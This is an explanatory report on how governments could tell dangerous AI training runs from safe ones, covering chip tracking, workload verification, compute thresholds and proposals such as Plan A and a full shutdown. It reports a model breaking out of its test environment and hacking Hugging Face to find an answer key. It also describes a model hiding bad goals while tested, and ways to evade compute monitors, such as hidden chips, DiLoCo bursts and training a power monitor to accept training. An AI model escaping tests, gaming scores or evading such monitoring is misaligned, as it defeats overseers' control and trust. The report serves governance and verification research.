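# Telling Dangerous AI Training Runs from Safe Ones: What Governments Would Need, and the Fallbacks of Shutdown and Mutual Chip Destruction

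## Training runs, the dangers at issue and the plans proposed

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. Some AI researchers believe that one of the largest and most advanced runs could lead to a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and several groups now want governments to decide which runs may go ahead. Officials would have to tell dangerous runs from safe ones, sometimes before the run has begun. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, and about what governments should do if it isn't.

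### What happens in a training run

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a long list of numbers (its parameters) and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. At the start of a training run, the parameters are random. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, but it can only continue a text.

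Later stages of training make the model useful. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a checker scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Nobody writes the resulting habits and goals into the model by hand. Developers find out what they have made mostly by testing it afterwards, which is a large part of why these runs are hard to judge in advance.

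The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a common rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the adjustment. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments of text, the rule gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 4,800 years to do this, and 20,000 such chips would take about three months. The chips have to pool their adjustments after every step, so developers normally pack them close together and join them with very fast links.

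*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that frontier runs, meaning those at or near the highest general capability yet reached, take many thousands of advanced chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of one of the plans below, describes the sites as data centres the size of small cities that draw entire power plants' worth of electricity. Only a few companies can design the chips, and only a few factories can make them. This scale and the small number of suppliers are why people think a government could find the runs. But Alexander also warns that better chips and algorithms could one day make a dangerous run possible on academic hardware.

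Running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference. Each question is largely independent of the others, so the chips need to exchange much less data than in training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that limiting the bandwidth between chips could make a data centre very inefficient for training while it still served customers. But training and inference are not fully separate. The same chips can do both, and reinforcement learning itself involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce many attempts before they can be scored.

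### What would make a run existentially dangerous

A training run is existentially dangerous if it could lead to human extinction or to humanity permanently losing its say in its own future. The literature describes four main ways this could happen.

Loss of control comes first on most lists of AI dangers. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, define it as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that do not match our interests. They regard it as the default outcome if companies soon build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not under present race conditions. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave concealment as a core reason the problem is hard. A capable model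 with the wrong goals might recognise its situation and behave well until it no longer had to, and the usual cycle of testing and repair would then miss the most important fault.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. It is dangerous because it leaves less time to notice the other problems, even if it harms no one directly. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and his team guesses that superintelligence would follow within roughly a few months to a year. A regulator might then face a system built on a method that another AI had invented the week before.

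The third route is help with mass-casualty weapons. Kokotajlo places misuse by terrorists, criminals and small states last among his five worries, since better-funded defenders should also have better AI. He makes an exception for biological weapons, because a single effective pathogen may overcome any amount of defence. Barnett and Scher share his doubt about defence against biological weapons, and worry particularly about developers releasing highly capable models for anyone to download.

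Another danger is that whoever controls the model uses it to seize power. In *AI 2040*, a book-length scenario from July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a tiny group or a single person commands the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Cruder versions need less capability. A company could train a chatbot with a hidden loyalty and use it to sway an election, or a government could nationalise the leading laboratories. Unlike in loss of control, the training has worked and the model does exactly what its owner wants, so it would pass a test of whether it obeys its developer.

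Kokotajlo lists war between great powers third and mass unemployment fourth. Both depend more on the race between countries and on the economy than on anything an inspector could find in a single training run.

Many informed people argue that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses to the AI Futures Project's proposals in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the loudest objection and in some ways the best. The journalist Timothy B. Lee described "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, do not. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee but accepts that anyone who holds the sceptical view should oppose such plans. The objection applies less to the danger of AI-assisted weapons, since a model could help somebody make a pathogen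 without being superintelligent.

### Danger before release

Product regulation usually applies when a product reaches the public. For AI that may be too late, as an incident in the summer of 2026 shows. OpenAI was giving its most advanced model a very difficult hacking test. The model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of the closed test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answer key. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI. According to Kokotajlo, Hugging Face's staff suspected an AI partly because the attack was so fast and the intruder went after cybersecurity data sets rather than money.

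Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The company did not give a public account until the end of July. Kokotajlo thinks no single element of the episode was new, since models had cheated before and had broken out of test environments when testers told them to. The model's goal also seems to have been short-term, a high score on a test, which makes the incident poor evidence about what a model with larger ambitions would do. The incident is still good evidence that a model can escape its developer's control during testing, weeks before outsiders hear of it.

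In an intelligence explosion, too, the AI systems doing the research would work mostly inside the company that built them. A chief executive or president trying to take power would have strong reasons to keep the best model unreleased. Only the weapons danger usually requires outsiders to get access to the model, through a public release, a theft of the parameters or a disloyal employee. A government that waits for release could still block some misuse, but it would have no control over the other three dangers, so the proposals concentrate on the training run and on what the developer does with the model immediately afterwards.

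### The choice a government faces

If a government can tell dangerous runs from safe ones, it can permit some and stop others. If it cannot, it can only allow every run, stop every frontier run, or rely on threats to deter the runs it fears. In practice the ability would be a matter of degree, and officials would make mistakes in both directions. Stopping a safe run sacrifices money, medical progress and perhaps a lead over a rival country. Approving a dangerous one could mean losing everything, with no chance to correct the policy afterwards.

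Kokotajlo's team wants governments to permit some training runs. He told 80,000 Hours that "literally our number one concern" is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous. A company, he said, could present its work as harmless alignment research (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend) when it was in effect training a superintelligence, and it would take an expert to see the difference. A few government auditors who visited occasionally might simply believe what the company told them. He expects such errors to be most likely early on, before officials and outside scientists have gained experience.

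Kokotajlo also said that anyone who is really afraid of regulators making mistakes should favour a full shutdown, because then there is no approval to get wrong. He thinks the risk is inherent for people who intend to build superintelligence, because every alternative he has looked at has regulators who know less or companies that regulate themselves. This is a significant admission from an advocate of case-by-case permission, but he gives no figure for how much fear would justify a shutdown. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt his preferred plan. He still prefers it to a shutdown, mainly because he expects a shutdown agreement to collapse and the race to resume at full speed. He says he might switch if he came to believe that such agreements could hold for decades.

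In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that humans working with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. If he is right, a well-staffed regulator could follow the best available science and still approve a fatal training run.

### The plans and the parties

The AI Futures Project sets out five courses that an American president might take around 2029:

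- Plan D, for "default", lets the companies race through an intelligence explosion as fast as they can in order to beat China.
- Plan C, "burn the lead", adds safety rules but slows the companies by a few months at most, since Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at only about six months.
- Plan B does the same and also holds China back against its will, with measures that run from strict export controls through cyber sabotage to military strikes.
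- Plan S, "shut it all down", halts the creation of new frontier models by international agreement, though in the project's version people may go on using the existing ones.
- Plan A, the project's own recommendation, is a verified US–China slowdown in which companies publish their frontier research, each country regulates its own industry, and each side can destroy the other's newly built data centres if the deal breaks down.

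In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

The plans differ a good deal in how much they depend on official judgement. Under Plan D, nobody has to judge a run. Under Plans B and C, regulators would have only months to judge runs, because a longer examination would use up the lead. Under Plan S, inspectors would determine whether a run is a frontier run, which is easier than determining whether it is dangerous and could often be done by counting chips. Plan A depends on judgement the most, since regulators would have to approve runs of steadily rising capability for about a decade.

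MIRI wants a halt. Barnett and Scher propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI on demand, and then use it for as long as safety requires, potentially decades. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out possible terms. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

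The laboratories want to keep building, but they have become more open to limits. In the summer of 2026, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both called the idea reasonable, Kokotajlo told Lawfare. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of both companies and others made that September. Some critics think governments should regulate the uses of AI or strengthen society's defences against it instead of deciding which training runs may proceed.

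## Finding large training runs and checking what the chips are doing

Nearly every plan that limits training needs somebody to know where the AI chips are and what they are doing, even if its rules never mention chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company told to wait for approval before a training run could start the run on chips that its auditors cannot see. The auditors therefore have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no others.

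### Counting the chips

Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have much of it.

Astral Codex Ten describes how governments would count AI chips under Plan A. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China can make them. The American and Chinese governments would order these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would follow each new chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. To find chips already sold, the governments would check the makers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

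Governments could also look for secret data centres directly, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect chip tracking to be more reliable because hidden sites may be hard to detect and the chip supply chain is narrow. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, so an inspector looking for a single enormous building could miss a run spread over a dozen ordinary data centres.

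Once inspectors have counted the chips, they have to make sure nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting sites, counting chips and installing security cameras. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. This method requires no site visits and may disclose only the chip's general location. Its weakness is that the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place.

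### Declaring data centres

Owners would also have to declare their data centres. The United States is moving towards something similar for other reasons. On 27 November 2026 the federal Energy Information Administration proposed a yearly survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A bill from two members of Congress would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

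An AI chip draws roughly one to two kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so a 1-megawatt site holds perhaps 500 to 1,000 chips and a 50-megawatt site 25,000 to 50,000. A regulator relying on the 50-megawatt threshold could overlook a site with 20,000 chips, which is enough for a very large training run. Both proposals are about energy and the environment, so an AI regulator would have to add its own questions about chips and their use.

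A government can check some of what chip owners declare without entering their sites. Satellite images show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site that uses much more electricity than its declared chips need may contain undeclared ones. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help. But in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect such methods to show only the broad outline of another state's activity, such as its investment in compute and power. The inspecting government needs the other state's cooperation to learn what the chips are calculating.

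### How much compute the count would miss

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies, though he called the remaining 1 per cent "a bit uncertain". The estimate comes from his own team's supplement on compute. The same team also produced the 98.5 per cent figure above, which is instead the share of existing chips that governments could trace.

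The main disagreement is over whether small sites can safely be ignored. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many locations with little loss of efficiency, so the rules would have to cover small data centres too. They call this assumption pessimistic and chose it so that their proposals would hold up in a bad scenario. Scher and Thiergart think a cheating state would probably spread its training this way, and they mention sites of about 5,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, one such site would take about a year to complete a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four would take about three months if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency.

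Kokotajlo answers that hidden projects would be too slow to matter for some years. If a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years on 1 per cent of the compute, he argues, the open projects should get there in a few months. This is a good argument about who would win a race, but it is weaker for biological weapons, because a model far behind the frontier could still be dangerous.

### Logs, auditors and inspectors

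*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds prototypes of checking equipment, lists some claims that a data centre might have to prove once its chips have been located: that the chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. The last claim is much harder to establish.

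The least technical approach is to audit the company's books. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that the company log every job with its type, the model involved and the chip-hours used. Auditors check the log and the company publishes the totals, which might show, for example, that research on new capabilities has fallen from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a million chips could still misreport the work of 60,000.

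A coarse rule might still work despite errors of that size. Kokotajlo suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks officials could enforce this without much expertise and guesses, off the top of his head, that it would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

Inspectors who are allowed to read the code can usually tell whether a job is training, but they also see the company's trade secrets. Periodic visits also leave gaps. Kokotajlo says that if auditors come once a month, staff may reason that they have a whole month before the next visit. Plan A would instead have companies publish the logs of their research data centres as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could watch continuously. Companies would give up nearly all secrecy about research, although the data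 centres that serve customers would stay private. Most of the technical methods are meant to reveal enough about the chips with less disclosure.

### Limiting the network between chips

Limiting the traffic between chips would hamper training far more than inference, because the chips in a training run have to pool their adjustments after every step.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of adjustments comes to about 1.3 terabytes, which each copy of the model must both send and receive. With ten seconds per step, the traffic is on the order of 10¹¹ bytes a second. For inference, they take a group of 72 chips, each producing about 10,000 word fragments a second at two bytes a fragment:

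72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 million bytes per second

A cap slightly above the second figure would let the chips serve customers but make large-scale training extremely slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation up to 700 kilobytes, both below their proposed cap of one megabyte a second. They then tried to evade the cap using DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone, here for 500 steps, before pooling its adjustments. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the machines still exchanged it in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor detected.

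The method discloses only how much data moves, and the data can stay encrypted. A simple version takes engineers a couple of weeks to set up and needs no new equipment, but it is easy to fake because the monitoring software runs on the company's own machines. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical version in which, for instance, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very narrow connection to everything else. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. Such a group could still train a model by itself, but at the speed assumed above, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 37 years. The greater threat is that a better version of DiLoCo could let many groups train a model together while staying under the cap on data movement.

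### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the calculations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes recording the traffic into and out of each group of chips. The company keeps the record, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that commits the company to the exact contents without disclosing them. Later, the verifier picks entries at random. The company then has to feed the originals into a computer with no network connection, which repeats the calculation and compares the results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that this computer would disclose its findings only in a format both sides had agreed on beforehand.

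Checking a random sample of entries takes less work than checking them all. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss all the false ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1 per cent of the entries are false, 300 checks leave about a 5 per cent chance of missing the fraud. When 0.1 per cent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to get the same chance.

The computer that does the re-running is the hard part, because the verifier must trust its answers and the company must trust that it leaks nothing. Scher and Thiergart called such mutually trusted equipment "a tall order" in 2024. The newer MIRI design tries to avoid the problem by repeating each calculation on separate machines and comparing the results, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

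Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the trusted computer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development. They would cover only the answers a verifier asks about, so someone would still have to account for what the chips do the rest of the time.

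### Sealed devices and features built into chips

If the company recorded its own traffic, it could leave things out. Several designs therefore put a sealed device called a network tap on the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, describes one that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Basic engineering problems remain. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that splitting the light in an optical cable may leave the signal too weak without an amplifier, and that nobody has yet established whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time.

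A much simpler device measures the electric current a GPU draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded this current with a coil outside the chip and fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities, idling and inference. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with real inference, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

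This result is encouraging because Scher and Thiergart had thought a determined state would make it difficult to classify a chip's work by its power use. But the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a monitor each would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would need some way to combine or filter them. Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording normal activity, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and miss it afterwards without any sign of a fault.

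Built-in hardware could also check what chips are doing. In one family of designs, a secure processor beside the AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory, compares them with the declared work and controls which other chips the AI chip can connect to. A casing destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The verifier can learn whether the work matches the declaration without seeing the work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some Nvidia chips already have protected areas that run only approved code, though these may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. A related proposal would let a rival country switch the chips off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and observes that engineers have hardly examined most of the ones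 policy proposals rely on.

### Cost and readiness

According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Kokotajlo's case, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and the checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. That is $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. These figures are forecasts for equipment that is mostly still in development. The software limiter costs almost nothing but gives little protection against a dishonest operator. The price of a secure system depends partly on the manufacturing problems that Cankaya describes.

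The sources disagree more clearly about time. Astral Codex Ten gives a timeline of one to two years for the technology in Plan A. Harack and colleagues rate agreements by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. They answer "No" for today and "Yes" after five years for rules about computations in data centres, and "No" and then "Maybe" for an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies. Scher and Thiergart also say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first.

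Recent progress supports the slower estimates. *Fides*, which describes an open-source prototype of a network tap, reports that Amodo Design divided the engineering for Plan A's main method into 17 pieces of work and graded only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for inference.

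### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

Most of these methods work best if training and inference are separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. Most of the chips spend most of their time generating attempts to be scored, which looks much like serving customers. A smaller group calculates updates to the model's parameters and sends the new parameters back before the next round.

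A developer could therefore generate attempts on thousands of declared chips, send them out as text, and train on them using a few hidden chips elsewhere. A network cap would slow the return of the new parameters. At one megabyte a second, all the parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 15 days to arrive. But some training methods, such as LoRA, change only a small part of the model. An update one hundredth the size would arrive in under four hours, which is slow but perhaps workable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would stop this kind of training. Re-running samples offers better protection, since a model with altered parameters would tend to give different answers from the approved one.

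Inference can also speed up AI research, even on chips that do no training. A company runs inference when it uses its own model to design experiments and write code, and it would do a great deal of this in an intelligence explosion. Lifland wants auditors to separate internal from external use partly for this reason. They would also have to check that a model supposedly serving outside customers was not doing research for the company.

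Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the available effort into proving that chips do only inference. Such proof could support a worldwide pause on training, but a government that allows some runs, as under Plan A, must also check the training itself, which Lui considers more technically demanding.

### What the measurements leave out

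A working system of this kind would show that a training run was taking place and how large it was. Two runs of the same size on the same chips could look alike to a power monitor or a network limiter even if one was improving a model's translations and the other was teaching it to break into computers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough. Re-running samples can show that a developer used the code and data it declared, but someone still has to decide whether they will produce a dangerous model.

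Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this gap. Ideally, they would have governments approve development based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, but they think AI safety is too poorly understood for that. They use the size of the run as a substitute. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project similarly complains that Plan A explains at length how governments would see all use of compute but includes no procedure for deciding what to allow.

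## Judging a run before it starts

Before a run begins, a developer can tell a regulator how much compute and what data it will use, which training methods it will apply, and how capable it expects the model to be. Compute is the easiest of these to check, because officials can estimate it from the number of chips. Existing laws therefore rely mainly on compute.

### Working out the size

A regulator can estimate the size of the pretraining stage from the design alone, using the rule of thumb FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are word fragments. The parameter count should include only those the model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10²⁴ listed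 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Using all 671 billion gives an answer 18 times too high.

The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning. A second estimate, from the hardware, covers every stage:

FLOP ≈ chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

"Useful" matters here because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. A chip with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. A thousand such chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the same speed per chip, other runs would take this long:

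| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 14 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A regulator can compare the estimate based on the declared design with the one based on the hardware. If the design needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer has reserved enough chips for 3 × 10²⁵, the regulator can ask what the extra chips are for. The hardware estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since chips run about twice as fast when they calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An error of that size is tolerable when the legal thresholds are ten times apart.

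Data and methods reveal more about what a model will be able to do. Training a model on virus genomes or rewarding it for breaking into computers is a reason to worry about weapons. But nobody can read trillions of tokens, and a developer may describe its methods vaguely or change them halfway through the run.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training starts. It must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can apply these duties to a model trained with less compute because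 of its abilities or its number of users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

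President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10²⁶, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It required companies to report planned and current runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests. It also covered data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

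None of these three rules requires a developer to get permission before training. Crossing a threshold mostly means more testing and disclosure, though the European Commission can later restrict a model's sale. The treaty drafted at MIRI is much stricter, partly because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities would appear. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

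### Why thresholds drift

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a compute threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if any model that can be trained below the threshold is safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions.

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that first required 10²⁴ FLOP would require 10²⁴ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²³, two years later. A regulator would have to lower the threshold ninefold to keep catching it. A capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would drop below the European threshold in a little over two years.

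A factor of three a year is the low end of current estimates, and Barnett cites a high end of 60. The range is so wide partly because some researchers measure how well models predict text, while others compare test scores, which also reflect better reinforcement learning. At 60 times a year, the same capability would take 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP after two years, which 1,000 chips could do in about 12 minutes. Extending such a rate for long would be rash, but even a tenfold yearly gain would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold within a year.

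The compute threshold in existing laws already misses some frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks its training is more efficient.

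*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a hidden site with 5,000 chips could finish a run in two months. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

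Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosures. He thinks a developer with no limits on its pace might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is an argument for limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research, as some proposals do, instead of the size of each run.

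Distillation makes it even easier to get a capable model from a small run. A strong model writes answers and reasoning, and the developer trains a weaker model to imitate them. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of such text takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 75 minutes on 1,000 chips. The weaker model gains some of the benefit of the stronger one's training with a tiny fraction of the compute. The European law counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but that is a small part of the compute used to create the stronger model.

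A finished model can also do better by using more compute on each question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition and extra inference to more methodical thinking. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 with charts showing that scores on a mathematics competition rose with both. The charts plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times more compute. A regulator might therefore approve a model that later proves much stronger when someone with a large budget runs it. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

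### How well anyone can forecast abilities

Developers can predict some properties of a large model by training a series of small ones, plotting how the prediction error falls as compute rises, and extending the curve. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 did very well on one reasoning task where earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

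Forecasts of overall ability are fairly good while methods stay the same. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extends its trend to make what it calls a naive forecast. The trend has been smooth for long stretches, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted data it had not seen. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures they examined.

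An individual company's progress is harder to predict than the industry's. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing collection of posts, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. If so, a regulator who projected Anthropic's progress from its own record would have underestimated it just as the company was catching up with the frontier. An application to train with a new method may deserve more suspicion than one to repeat an old method on more chips.

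AI models' error in predicting text has also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the old trend for nine months from February 2026 would have put the fall at less than 0.02, while the new rate gives about 0.12.

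Even a perfect forecast of this number would not tell a regulator which skills the model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is the main weakness of forecasting for a safety regulator, who needs to know whether a model will be able to design a pathogen or escape a test environment and can learn little about that from an average.

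### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI published those figures because it wants developers to base limits on them. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

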